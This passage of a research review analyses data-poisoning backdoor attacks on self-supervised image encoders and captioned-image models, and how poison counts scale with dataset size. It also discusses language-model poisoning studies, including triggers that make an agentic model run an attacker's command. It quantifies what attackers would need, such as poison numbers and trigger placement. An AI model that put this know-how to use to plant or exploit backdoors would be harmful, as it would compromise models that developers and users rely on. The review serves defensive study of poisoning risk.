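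Rarity may also work against the attacker, because a backdoor into a category that the classifier barely recognizes may not work well. The same study found that models trained on captioned pictures do worse on rarer concepts. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain takes several times as many examples. Liu and colleagues saw signs that weak recognition hinders the attack in PoisonedEncoder, which had a 100% success rate for most target categories but only 11% for dogs and 56% for monkeys. The classifier was least accurate on those two categories, at about 50% and 54%, against an average of 72% for the others.

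Zhang and colleagues found a stronger effect with captioned pictures. They trained on half a million picture-caption pairs and tried an earlier attack that puts the target's name in the captions of pictures containing the trigger. It succeeded at least 94% of the time for street signs and ski masks but almost never for Rottweilers, komondors (a Hungarian sheepdog) and lorikeets. Only a few pairs in the data related to those three animals, so the model hadn't learned to connect their names to their looks. Zhang and colleagues' own attack used additional poisons to teach the model that connection and succeeded 57–89% of the time for these animals.

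An image-only encoder doesn't have to learn names, so it avoids that problem. CorruptEncoder succeeded about 90% of the time with the African hunting dog, a category missing from the training set. The training set did include many other dogs, which may have been enough. Something with no close relatives in the data, such as an unusual medical device, could be harder to attack, but none of these experiments tested that.

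An attacker may also be able to target a common category through a rarer one within it. On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler picture, and the five categories that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds, including the Doberman and the Staffordshire bullterrier. A classifier with a single category for all dogs would presumably label all of these misclassified pictures "dog." An attacker might then get pictures classified as dogs by outnumbering the pictures of one rare breed instead of those of all the dogs on the web. Nobody has tested this on a large dataset, but it gives a reason to doubt that millions of natural pictures make a common category safe.

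### Whether the share matters in itself

This arithmetic assumes that the within-category share matters, but no experiment in these studies isolates its effect. Isolating it would require changing the number of clean pictures that show the target while keeping the number of poisons and the size of the dataset fixed.

When Saha and colleagues poisoned all of a category's pictures instead of half, false positives rose from 461 to 1,683. The larger share of the category poisoned may explain why false positives more than tripled while the number of poisons only doubled, since no clean pictures remained to weaken the attack. But the number of poisons and the poisoned fraction of the training set also doubled, and either could have caused the rise if attacks strengthen quickly past some threshold.

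The same team came closest to a proper test on the full ImageNet, perhaps unintentionally. In one run, they poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler pictures. In another, they poisoned about the same number of cat pictures, a tenth of those in each of ten categories, including tabbies, lynxes and tigers. Poisons made up 0.1% of the dataset in both runs. The trigger caused 1,013 pictures to be misclassified as Rottweiler in the first run. In the second, it caused 1,538 to be misclassified as Egyptian cat, 608 as tabby cat and 561 as tiger cat, and five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats. Poisoning a tenth of a category's pictures instead of all of them didn't visibly weaken the attack.

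This comparison is only weak evidence against the share. It consists of one run for dogs and one for cats, and this attack's success varied more than tenfold between categories on ImageNet-100. The ten kinds of cats also look alike, so poisons in one may have helped the attack on the others.

Other results don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues tested datasets of different sizes but kept the target category out of all of them, so the attacker's share of target pictures was always 100%. CorruptEncoder did slightly better in their test with clean pictures of the target than in the tests without them. Noisy Alignment also did better when the target came from the training set's own categories. If clean pictures only competed with the poisons, both attacks should have done worse. Clean pictures may also help the attacker by teaching the encoder what the category looks like, in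 which case the best target would be neither very common nor completely absent. But this is speculation, because the tests with and without clean pictures used different targets.

A direct test would need little compute by the standards of this field. A researcher could add 650 poisons to ImageNet-100, vary the number of clean target pictures from none to 1,300, and keep the dataset the same size by adding clean pictures of other things. The poisoned share of target pictures would then range from 100% down to 33%, with everything else nearly constant. At the settings of Saha and colleagues, each MoCo v2 run takes about 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards, so testing five shares for each of three categories would take about a week.

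## Does a bigger dataset need more poisons?

In ImageNet-100, 650 poisoned images were enough for a partial backdoor. To apply that result to a training set thousands of times as large, we need a rule for how the number of poisons required grows with dataset size, and the three obvious rules give very different answers.

An attack's success may depend on the number of poisons, their share of the whole dataset or their share of the target category. For each possibility, the table shows how many poisons are needed to match the original attack, which poisoned 0.5% of the dataset and half of the target category.

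| What decides success | Poisons needed, DINOv2 | Poisons needed, DINOv3, largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 650 | 650 |
| Within-category share, target in 0.001% of pictures | 1,400 | 17,000 |
| Within-category share, target in 1% of pictures, as in ImageNet-100 | 1.4 million | 17 million |
| Poison fraction | 710,000 | 8.4 million |

These are the numbers of poisons in the final training set, and curation can change the poisoned fraction before the set is finished. The figure in the 1% row is twice what the fraction rule gives because a web attacker adds pictures, whereas the Rottweiler experiment altered existing ones.

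If the required number of poisons grows as N^β, where N is the size of the dataset, the count rule corresponds to β = 0 and the fraction rule to β = 1. The true value of β could also lie between them. With β = 0.5, a tenfold larger dataset needs about three times as many poisons, and the 650 poisons become about 75,000 for DINOv3.

Researchers can distinguish the count rule from the fraction rule only by changing the size of the dataset. If they add clean pictures and keep the number of poisons fixed, the attack should weaken under the fraction rule but stay the same under the count rule. If they also add enough poisons to keep the fraction fixed, the attack should strengthen under the count rule but stay the same under the fraction rule.

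### Image-only encoders

Saha and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images, which gives a scale for judging results from other datasets. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the average number of false positives fell from 1,683 when 1% of the images were poisoned to 461 at 0.5%. At 0.05%, or about 65 poisons, it was barely above the 23 that clean encoders produced. Because the dataset stayed the same size, these results cannot show whether a bigger one needs more poisons.

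The same team's ImageNet run, which poisoned all 1,300 or so Rottweiler pictures, comes closer to a test. It produced 1,013 false positives, about 2% of the 50,000 validation pictures, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. In ImageNet-100, the rate reached 34% with a similar number of poisons, which also made up the whole target category. The main difference was that poisons made up a ten times smaller fraction of the full ImageNet dataset. On the face of it, this favors the fraction rule.

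The result also gives a rough estimate of how the required number of poisons grows with dataset size. In ImageNet, 1,300 poisons achieved a success rate of 2%, which lies between the rates for 65 and 650 poisons in ImageNet-100, a dataset a tenth the size. The tenfold increase in size therefore raised the number of poisons needed for that success rate by a factor of between 2 and 20. The count rule predicts a factor of 1, and the fraction rule predicts a factor of 10.

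This comparison supports only a cautious conclusion because it sets one run, which targeted Rottweilers, against an average over ten target categories. The choice of Rottweilers probably didn't distort the comparison, though. With MoCo v2 and 650 poisons in ImageNet-100, targeting Rottweilers produced 458 false positives, almost exactly the average.

The number of categories is a bigger problem. ImageNet has ten times as many as ImageNet-100, including many similar dog breeds, so a triggered picture encoded near the Rottweilers can easily be classified as a Doberman. Saha and colleagues published the number of false positives only for Rottweilers, although other breeds gained some too. In their run with poisoned cats, the top three cat categories together received 2,707 pictures, or more than 5%. The 2% for Rottweilers therefore probably understates how much the trigger shifted pictures toward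 dogs in general.

Lost accuracy is a second measure, one that doesn't depend on which breed the classifier assigns to a picture. On the full ImageNet, the classifier got 25.1% of triggered pictures right with a clean encoder and 19.5% with the poisoned one, so poisoning reduced its correct answers by 22%. On ImageNet-100, with the same patch and target, 650 poisons reduced them by 24%. By this measure, a dataset ten times as large needed only slightly more than twice as many poisons for a similar loss.

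At that rate, an attacker would need about 11,000 poisons in the largest part of the DINOv3 data to match the effect of 650 in ImageNet-100. But this measure is also flawed, because it uses the patch that lowered accuracy by 16 points even when it appeared on random pictures. Some of the lost correct answers may therefore reflect general confusion rather than a shift toward Rottweilers.

### Pictures with captions

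Much of the case for a constant poison count in vision comes from models trained on captioned pictures. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put 300 pictures containing the trigger, with captions about the target, in training sets of 50,000 to 3 million image-caption pairs. The backdoor was about equally strong at every size, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, the backdoor kept its strength in sets of up to a million pairs but was weaker at two and three million.

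This rules out an attack whose strength falls steadily with the fraction of poisoned data, but the attack could still need a minimum fraction. With 75 poisons, it worked at 0.0075% and weakened at about 0.004%, while 300 poisons were never tested below 0.01%. A threshold between 0.004% and 0.0075% would explain all these results. If it applied to the largest part of the DINOv3 data, the attacker would need roughly 60,000 to 130,000 poisons. Testing 300 poisons in 10 million pairs, or 0.003%, would have shown whether such a threshold exists, but Carlini and Terzis found training on larger datasets too expensive and shrank theirs instead.

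To save computing, they also used an indirect measure of the backdoor's strength:

z = (mean similarity of two triggered pictures − mean similarity of two ordinary pictures) / (spread of the similarities between ordinary pictures)

A high z means that the encoder recognizes the trigger and places pictures that carry it close together, but not necessarily near the target. When Carlini and Terzis measured success directly, 300 poisons in 3 million pairs worked about half the time on models that classified pictures by comparing them with written category names. A backdoor that worked in this test sometimes failed on linear classifiers fitted to the embeddings.

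The same paper's claim that one poison in a million can be enough comes from a different attack, which uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. Three poisons among 3 million pairs succeeded 40% of the time. In a different collection of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. The success rate halved even though the fraction of poisons was the same and their count was five times as high, which neither rule predicts. The two collections differ in more than size, so their captions may explain the gap.

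Larger networks were easier to attack. Carlini and Terzis never managed to plant the backdoor in a network with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the attack sometimes worked fully and sometimes hardly at all, and with 30 million it worked every time. If this also holds for image-only encoders, results from a ResNet-18 understate how easily an attacker could poison the much larger DINOv3. Larger networks are usually trained on larger datasets, so the effects of network size and dataset size could partly cancel out.

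In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) kept the poisons at 0.24% of the dataset while varying its size. They further trained a finished CLIP model on captioned photographs, pairing some captions about boats with pictures of dogs so that a search for boats would return dogs. Using the full dataset, half of it or a quarter of it made no consistent difference to the attack's strength, although the number of poisoned pictures fell from 284 to about 71. Raising the fraction of poisons within the full dataset strengthened the attack.

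Together, these two results suggest that the attack's success depends on the fraction of poisons in the dataset rather than their number, at least across a fourfold range. It could just as well depend on the poisons' share of their category, because the team shrank every category by the same proportion. But this attack has no trigger, so its poisons compete with all the correct captions of boat pictures. Triggered poisons face little such competition because clean data hardly ever contain the trigger. Clean data may weaken an attack mainly when they contradict it, which would explain why the boat attack's success followed the fraction while 300 triggered pictures kept working in ever larger datasets.

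### Labeled pictures

Attacks on labeled data show that it is risky to assume dataset size affects every attack the same way. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000 while keeping 1% of the pictures poisoned. The first two attacks in the table plant a trigger, and the other two aim to get one chosen picture misclassified.

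| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 200 in 20,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |

Under the fraction rule, the success rate would stay the same across each row. The clean-label backdoor instead seems to need a minimum number of poisons. It had almost no effect with 200, worked 30% of the time with 300, and worked 92% of the time with 500. This isn't conclusive, because the classifier learned from scratch and would learn very little of anything from a few hundred pictures. Convex polytope became much weaker as the dataset grew, even though the number of poisons rose a hundredfold.

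The same paper contains a second series of tests in a standardized setting, where the attacker knows the network and the victim trains only the final classifier. With the number of poisons fixed at 250, increasing the dataset from 2,500 pictures to 25,000 cut the success rate of feature collision from 93% to 14% and that of convex polytope from 49% to 2%. Clean data therefore offer protection against these attacks. The two backdoors barely worked in that setting at any dataset size, so the comparison doesn't extend to triggers.

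### Language models

Experiments on language models provide the strongest evidence that the number of poisons needed stays constant as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase immediately followed by gibberish. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

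With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The poisons made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size.

A minimum poisoned fraction can't explain these results, though it can explain Carlini and Terzis's. For the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0014% of the text and failed, whereas for the largest, 250 made up about a ninth of that fraction and worked.

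The main objection is that model and dataset grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden an effect of dilution, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that dilution may weaken the attack somewhat. They partly addressed this by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with similar results. They also poisoned the later training of a finished 8-billion-parameter model, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. This is the widest range of dilution tested at a fixed model size in any of these studies.

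Newer work supports the idea that the number of poisons matters, but not that 250 are enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to outside tools. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Its success showed no steady trend with the fraction of poisons. However, the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, too narrow a range to show what happens when clean examples outnumber poisons by a million to one.

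Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more demanding behavior, in which a trigger makes the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer even after several further rounds of clean training. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when they poisoned 0.1% of the text, 0.8% of prompts when they poisoned 0.01%, and 1.4% when they poisoned 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents.

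Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, with very little effect. They kept the amount of text fixed, so they didn't test dilution, and they ran each of the lower poisoning fractions only once. But their results show that the number of poisons needed can depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how much clean training follows. Later clean training matters less for an encoder that its users keep frozen.

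The larger model was again easier to poison. With a different trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 13% in a model with 600 million parameters to 93% in one with 4 billion, both trained on the same amount of text.

### Why captions and next words may matter

A simplified calculation shows why a constant count is plausible in the first place. A training program draws a batch of B examples, works out for each one the change to the network's weights that would reduce its loss (the gradient, g), and moves the weights by the average gradient times a constant, η. Each time the program draws a poison, the poison moves the weights by ηg/B. Over one pass through the data, m poisons therefore contribute about

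m × ηg/B.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this expression. Adding clean pictures makes the pass longer but doesn't by itself reduce what the poisons contribute. Clean pictures can protect the encoder only by pushing the weights back or by making the poisons' gradients smaller.

In a language model, the poison specifies the desired output. The loss on a poisoned document stays high until the model predicts gibberish after the trigger, so training keeps adjusting the model until it learns the backdoor. A caption works in much the same way, because the loss stays high until the triggered picture and the caption about the target have similar embeddings. Carlini and Terzis point out that the model could also achieve this by changing the caption's embedding. They used many different captions because changing the embeddings of one kind of picture is then easier than changing those of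 all the captions.

The loss on an image-only poison doesn't require the encoder to link the patch to Rottweilers, because the encoder can match the two views of a patched Rottweiler by the patch, the dog or the lawn. An encoder that has learned from a billion other pictures can probably match them by the dog alone. The loss would then already be low, and training on the poison would do little to link the patch to the breed. If so, clean data would weaken an image-only attack even without contradicting that link. This is the best theoretical reason, though not experimental evidence, to doubt that we can learn much about poisoning DINOv3 with pictures from poisoning a language model with 250 documents.

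In contrastive training, a poison's loss depends on the pictures the program compares it with. In the experiments by Saha and colleagues, MoCo v2 compared each view with a stored set of 65,536 recent embeddings. At a poison fraction of 0.5%, about 330 of these came from other poisons, so the patch didn't help the encoder distinguish a poisoned picture from those. If the largest DINOv3 dataset contained 650 poisons, the stored set would almost never include another one. The patch would then identify its picture nearly perfectly, and the encoder might rely on the patch more as a result. Diluting the poisons could therefore help an attacker in this respect. The DINO models don't compare pictures in this way, so the effect may not matter for them.

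*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies the question mathematically, using a single artificial neuron that learns from labeled data. As the poison fraction π shrinks, the trigger strength α that an attack needs grows as π^(−1/2) in a model that can't learn new features. It grows only as π^(−1/4) in a model that can, because the poisons create a detector for the trigger.

Going from ImageNet-100 to the largest DINOv3 set with the same 650 poisons cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of about 13,000. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be about 115 times as strong in the first case but only 11 times as strong in the second. The paper offers this to explain the constant poison count in large models. The fraction still matters in the formula, though much less than one might expect. The analysis also leaves out the effects of a finite training set and doesn't cover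 training without labels.

### How often training shows each poison

The calculation above is for a single pass through the data, and the number of passes varies widely. Saha and colleagues trained their MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF encoders for 200 passes and their MAE encoders for 800. A MoCo v2 encoder was trained on the 650 poisons about 130,000 times in total, with different crops and colors each time.

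Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 for 625,000 steps with 3,072 images per step. Training therefore used 1.92 billion images, or about 13.5 passes through a dataset of 142 million. If all images were drawn equally often, 650 poisons would appear only about 8,800 times in total. The next table gives the number of poisons needed to reach 130,000 appearances in other training runs.

| Training run | Passes over the data | Poisons for 130,000 appearances |
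|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 200 | 650 |
| DINOv2 | 13.5 | 9,600 |
| Pixio | about 10 | 13,000 |
| SEER | about 1 | 130,000 |

If the total number of times poisons appear in training matters, even a version of the count rule requires thousands of poisons for DINOv2. This would be a one-time increase to make up for fewer passes over the data, and wouldn't keep growing with the dataset. It may also overstate what the attacker needs, since an encoder probably learns more from 9,600 different photographs than from 650 shown fifteen times as often.

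Evidence from other kinds of models suggests that a successful attack doesn't always need so many appearances. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, so their 300 poisons appeared about 9,000 times, about as often as 650 poisons would in DINOv2. Souly and colleagues successfully poisoned language models with only about 250 appearances. But in both cases the poisons specified the target directly, and an image-only encoder may need many more repetitions to learn a link that its loss doesn't require it to learn.

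The poisons would also be farther apart. In the MoCo v2 runs, each batch of 256 pictures contained 1.3 poisons on average. With 650 poisons in DINOv2's training data, only about one batch in 71 would contain any. Souly and colleagues found that spacing poisoned batches up to five steps apart made little difference, but that a long stretch of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. A gap of about 70 steps lies between these two cases, and it is unknown whether it would weaken the backdoor in an image-only encoder.

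### Which rule fits image-only encoders best

The fraction rule fits the image-only evidence best of the three simple rules, but only weakly. Its support comes from a single ImageNet run in which success fell from 34% to 2% while the number of poisons and their share of the category stayed the same. The greater number of dog breeds explains some of that fall, and the loss of accuracy in the same run suggests that dilution has a much milder effect. It is at least as plausible as the fraction rule that the required number of poisons grows with the dataset, but less than proportionally.

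For the largest part of the DINOv3 data, the estimates therefore range from roughly 11,000 to 8.4 million poisons for a backdoor as strong as the original one, before adjusting for the number of passes. Even the estimate of 11,000 requires extrapolating three orders of magnitude beyond ImageNet. The stronger attacks developed since then could lower both ends of the range, since they need fewer poisons in ImageNet-100. The number needed might also stay at 650 regardless of dataset size, but the case for this comes almost entirely from models whose training data include the target's name.

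A simple experiment would remove the biggest source of doubt. Researchers could again pretrain an encoder on the full ImageNet with 1,300 poisoned Rottweiler images, but fit and test the classifier on only the 100 categories of ImageNet-100. The classifier would then choose among the same categories as in the smaller experiment, so any remaining drop in the attack's success would have to come from the encoder.

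## What laboratory designs can and cannot show about real encoders

Even that experiment would test a small network on tidy photographs, with every poison already in the training set. Most controlled studies share these choices, some of which exaggerate the danger an attack would pose to a real encoder, while others understate it.

### Tidy pictures and a familiar task

ImageNet-100 has one main object per photograph and about the same number of photographs in each category. The equal category sizes probably exaggerate the risk to common subjects, which have far too many pictures on the web for an attacker to poison half of them. Having one main object per photograph seems to matter less, since CorruptEncoder also worked more than 90% of the time on encoders trained on everyday scenes. But nobody appears to have compared balanced and unbalanced versions of the same dataset, so whether equal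 category sizes exaggerate or understate the risk is mostly a guess.

Saha and colleagues also trained and tested their classifiers on the same 100 categories the encoder had seen in pretraining, with photographs from the same source. Real developers usually use different images and categories, so this choice probably exaggerates the risk too.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a similar point for labeled data by training networks on CIFAR-100 and then adapting them to poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. Compared with the attacks' original setups, success fell from 92% to 16% for feature collision, from 69% to 25% for the hidden-trigger backdoor and from 86% to 2% for the clean-label backdoor, but rose from 88% to 100% for convex polytope. The analogy to encoders is loose because the poisons were in the second round of training, not the pretraining. CorruptEncoder's success on pet photographs shows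 that a backdoor in an encoder can carry over to a different collection of pictures.

### Small networks and weak classifiers

The encoders in the original patch attack were not very good. Classifiers trained with 1% of the labels got 50% of ordinary pictures right when built on the clean MoCo v2 encoder, and 60% when built on BYOL.

In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) attacked the same ten categories, using MoCo v3 instead of MoCo v2 and a network about eight times as large. They also kept the patches away from the edges of the photographs, where random crops are more likely to cut them off. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 69%, and the attack's average success rate was 39%, compared with 9% for MoCo v2 in the original study.

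Two of the attacks were also tracked during training. After 20 passes over the data, the classifier got 24% of ordinary pictures right, and the trigger made it label 114 pictures as laptops. Accuracy rose to 52% after 60 passes and 69% after 200, while the number of pictures labeled as laptops rose to 2,390 and then 2,593. The goose backdoor grew more slowly, from 115 pictures to 1,758. Both backdoors grew stronger as the encoder improved, but each extra pass also showed the encoder the poisons again, so these results don't separate the effect of encoder quality from that of repetition.

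There is also some evidence that small, weak encoders make the risk look too high. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks on labeled data that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Pictures that clean models had classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. For some target categories, the success rate on these pictures was only 47%, compared with 94% on pictures that were difficult for clean models. A good encoder scores the right category further above the others, and a trigger has to overcome that margin. But Xu and colleagues left backdoors out of their study because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger. The results from Qian and colleagues are closer to the question, and they suggest that small, weak encoders make the risk look too low.

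Tests that fit the classifier on few labels also often understate the risk to a developer who has many. The clearest case is the failed Rottweiler attack on MSF. When the classifier was fitted on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the trigger's false positives rose from 14 to 382, against 21 for a clean encoder. For geese, the MSF count rose from 607 to 3,379. The poisoned pictures and the pretraining were the same in both tests. Not every backdoor grew stronger with more labels, and the BYOL goose count fell slightly, from 2,635 to 2,408.

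### What an attacker can reach

*DEFUSE* (2026), a method for detecting triggered pictures, considers both attackers who only add poisons to the unlabeled data and attackers who control the whole training process. The first kind is the one relevant to DINOv3, but in the experiments every poison reaches the training set undamaged, which gives the attacker a large advantage. This probably exaggerates the risk, although curation could also help the attacker by raising the fraction of poisoned images.

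In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 7% said the data were public. A backdoor attacker also needs to give the trained model an input containing the trigger, and only 5% described systems where outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 had altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice.

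By that standard, the 0.5% in the Rottweiler experiment is modest. The access figures also describe only the finished dataset, but an attacker may be able to change pictures at their public source. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47% used no public data, but about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources.

The companies that train web-scale encoders are an extreme case of that last group, and the survey provides little direct evidence about them. A third of the participants worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. The survey is more informative about people who use encoders. Almost half of the participants (48%) fine-tuned third-party models, meaning that they trained them further on their own data. A company that does this can secure its own data and still inherit a backdoor from the third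 party's encoder. Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor if it changes the whole network, but most of the laboratory tests can't measure this effect because they keep the encoder frozen.

Researchers have made similar criticisms of work on other kinds of poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) covers federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without pooling their data. It criticizes earlier studies for assuming that a large share of participants are malicious, and uses 1–10% instead. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) calls for more evidence that attackers could access the training data of language models.

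Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted where the first 100 results came from. The most common source supplied between 5 pictures (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). They point out that poisoning 10% of one category in a dataset with 1,000 equal categories would give an attacker control of only 0.01% of the data. Taking over a single website would therefore give an attacker control of very little of the data, although an attacker could post on many sites.

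### A pasted patch and a real sticker

In the original experiments, software pasted the patch onto each test picture at a fixed size, always sharp and facing the camera. That fairly tests an attacker who edits a file before uploading it. A sticker on a real object may appear at an angle, in bad light or far from the camera, and doubling the distance cuts its area in the picture to a quarter, so the experiments probably exaggerate the threat from such stickers.

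When Schwarzschild and colleagues shrank the patch in the hidden-trigger backdoor from 8 by 8 pixels to 3 by 3, on 32 by 32 pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 20%. They also flipped the target picture left to right, as a crude test of a changed viewpoint, in the two attacks that use no trigger. Success fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope. Those attacks depend on one exact photograph, so a flip should affect a patch-based attack less.

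The trigger's position also matters, at least with captioned pictures. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisons were enough to teach the encoder to recognize a patch that was always in the upper left corner, but had almost no effect when the patch was at a random spot in each poison. With several hundred or more poisons, random placement was more effective, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch was. The attacks that need the fewest poisons may therefore require the attacker to put the trigger in exactly the right place, which is easy when editing an image file but hard when the trigger is a physical object in the street.

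### The same attack on ten categories

The next table gives the success rate for each category. The rates for Saha and colleagues are calculated from false positives, and each entry in their three columns comes from a single encoder. Qian and colleagues averaged each of their entries over five runs. All the encoders were trained on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, and all the classifiers were trained on 1% of the labels.

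| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF | MoCo v3, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 9% | 20% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Tabby cat | 30% | 38% | 0.7% | 62% |
| Ambulance | 2% | 19% | 51% | 10% |
| Pickup truck | 2% | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Laptop | 11% | 37% | 27% | 52% |
| Goose | 7% | 53% | 12% | 36% |
| Pirate ship | 9% | 21% | 29% | 22% |
| Gas mask | 5% | 74% | 26% | 59% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 5% | 6% | 13% | 32% |
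| American lobster | 13% | 17% | 2% | 43% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 17% | 39% |

Ten results that vary this much give only a rough estimate of the average. For BYOL, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 29% average runs from about 14% to 45%. The interval assumes that the ten pairs of category and patch are a random sample of what attackers might choose, which is a generous assumption.

Some of the spread seems to come from the category or its patch. The attack did badly on pickup trucks with every training method, and its results on ambulances were near the bottom with both versions of MoCo. But with MSF it worked best on ambulances, using the same poisons that achieved 2% with MoCo v2. An attacker who didn't know the training method couldn't have predicted this.

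Each category had its own patch, and the patch may matter as much as the category. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, replacing the clean-label backdoor's patch with a different design cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 2%.

Spread like this also occurs outside encoders. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on pictures of airplanes in CIFAR-10, with eight trials of each. The average success rate was 79%, which describes hardly any of the attacks well, since 59% succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

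An average success rate can overstate or understate the risk, depending on what the attacker wants. Of the 30 encoders that Saha and colleagues poisoned with MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, only three put more than half of the triggered pictures in the target category. An attacker who needs one particular category should therefore expect a mediocre result, but one who would accept any category can plant several backdoors and use the one that works best. Chen and colleagues put up to four backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger, and the success rate was still 93%.

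### What counts as success

A false-positive count is easy to understand, but it depends on the size of the test set. The 1,013 false positives on the full ImageNet are 2% of its test images, but the same number would be 20% of the test images in ImageNet-100. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it is a percentage, but both measures need a comparison with a clean encoder.

Both also ignore errors that land anywhere except the target. In the full ImageNet run, Saha and colleagues list the target, Rottweiler, last among the five categories with the most false positives, all of them dog breeds. If that list is in descending order, the trigger caused the classifier to mislabel at least 5,000 pictures as one of those five breeds, or 10% of the test set, compared with 2% for Rottweiler alone. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' rerun of CorruptEncoder with BYOL, the success rate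 was only 20%, but accuracy fell from 73% on ordinary pictures to 40% on triggered ones. Covering part of a picture always lowers accuracy somewhat, so poisoning doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, an attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong did much better than the success rate suggests.

The third measure, the z-score of Carlini and Terzis, doesn't use a classifier. In one of their poisoned models, pairs of ordinary pictures had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for pairs of triggered pictures. The z-score varies much less from one training run to the next, so Carlini and Terzis could train 8 models for each condition instead of 32. But a high z-score doesn't show whether the triggered pictures are near the target category.

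The same encoder can look safe or unsafe depending on the classifier used with it. Some of the backdoors Carlini and Terzis planted worked on a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labeled pictures, but not on a linear one. The zero-shot classifier compares a picture's embedding z with the embedding t_c of a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for each category c, and picks the category with the highest t_c·z. In place of t_c, the linear classifier used weights w_c fitted to 50,000 labeled ImageNet photographs.

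They didn't determine the reason, but the formulas suggest one. The poisons pair triggered pictures with captions about the target, so training pushes those pictures' embeddings toward the embeddings of sentences about it. The linear classifier's weights w_c come from clean photographs and don't have to point in the same direction. A shift large enough to make the target's sentences the closest match may still fail to change the classifier's prediction because it is too small or slightly misdirected.

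The MSF Rottweiler encoder shows that the problem also affects image-only encoders, which have no text to compare pictures with. A company that tested it with 13 labeled pictures per category would have found nothing wrong. An attack's failure on one classifier is therefore poor evidence that the encoder is clean.

### What small experiments are good for

Researchers have good reason to work at this scale, because larger experiments take far more computing. Carlini and Terzis needed about 10,000 hours of graphics processor time for a single result, because they trained 32 models at each of three poison levels and each model took about 100 hours. Models trained on their larger collection, with 15 million pairs, took about 600 hours each, so the same experiment there would have taken nearly 60,000 hours. A web-scale encoder takes far more computing still, and one poisoned run wouldn't be enough.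 Because results vary between categories, researchers would need to train several poisoned encoders, plus a clean one for comparison.

Small experiments also allow control that a web-scale run doesn't. Saha and colleagues ran a test in which they removed the patch from one view. That test is much stronger evidence about how the attack works than a backdoor in a huge encoder would be, because nobody knows what else was in the huge encoder's data. And one working backdoor is enough to show that training without labels doesn't protect an encoder from this kind of attack.

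So the experiments support two claims well: such backdoors exist, and the patch attack works largely by making the two views easy to match. They don't provide a probability that a real encoder has a backdoor or will cause harm through one. That probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(somebody tries) × P(enough poisons get in) × P(the encoder learns the backdoor) × P(the attacker can use it),

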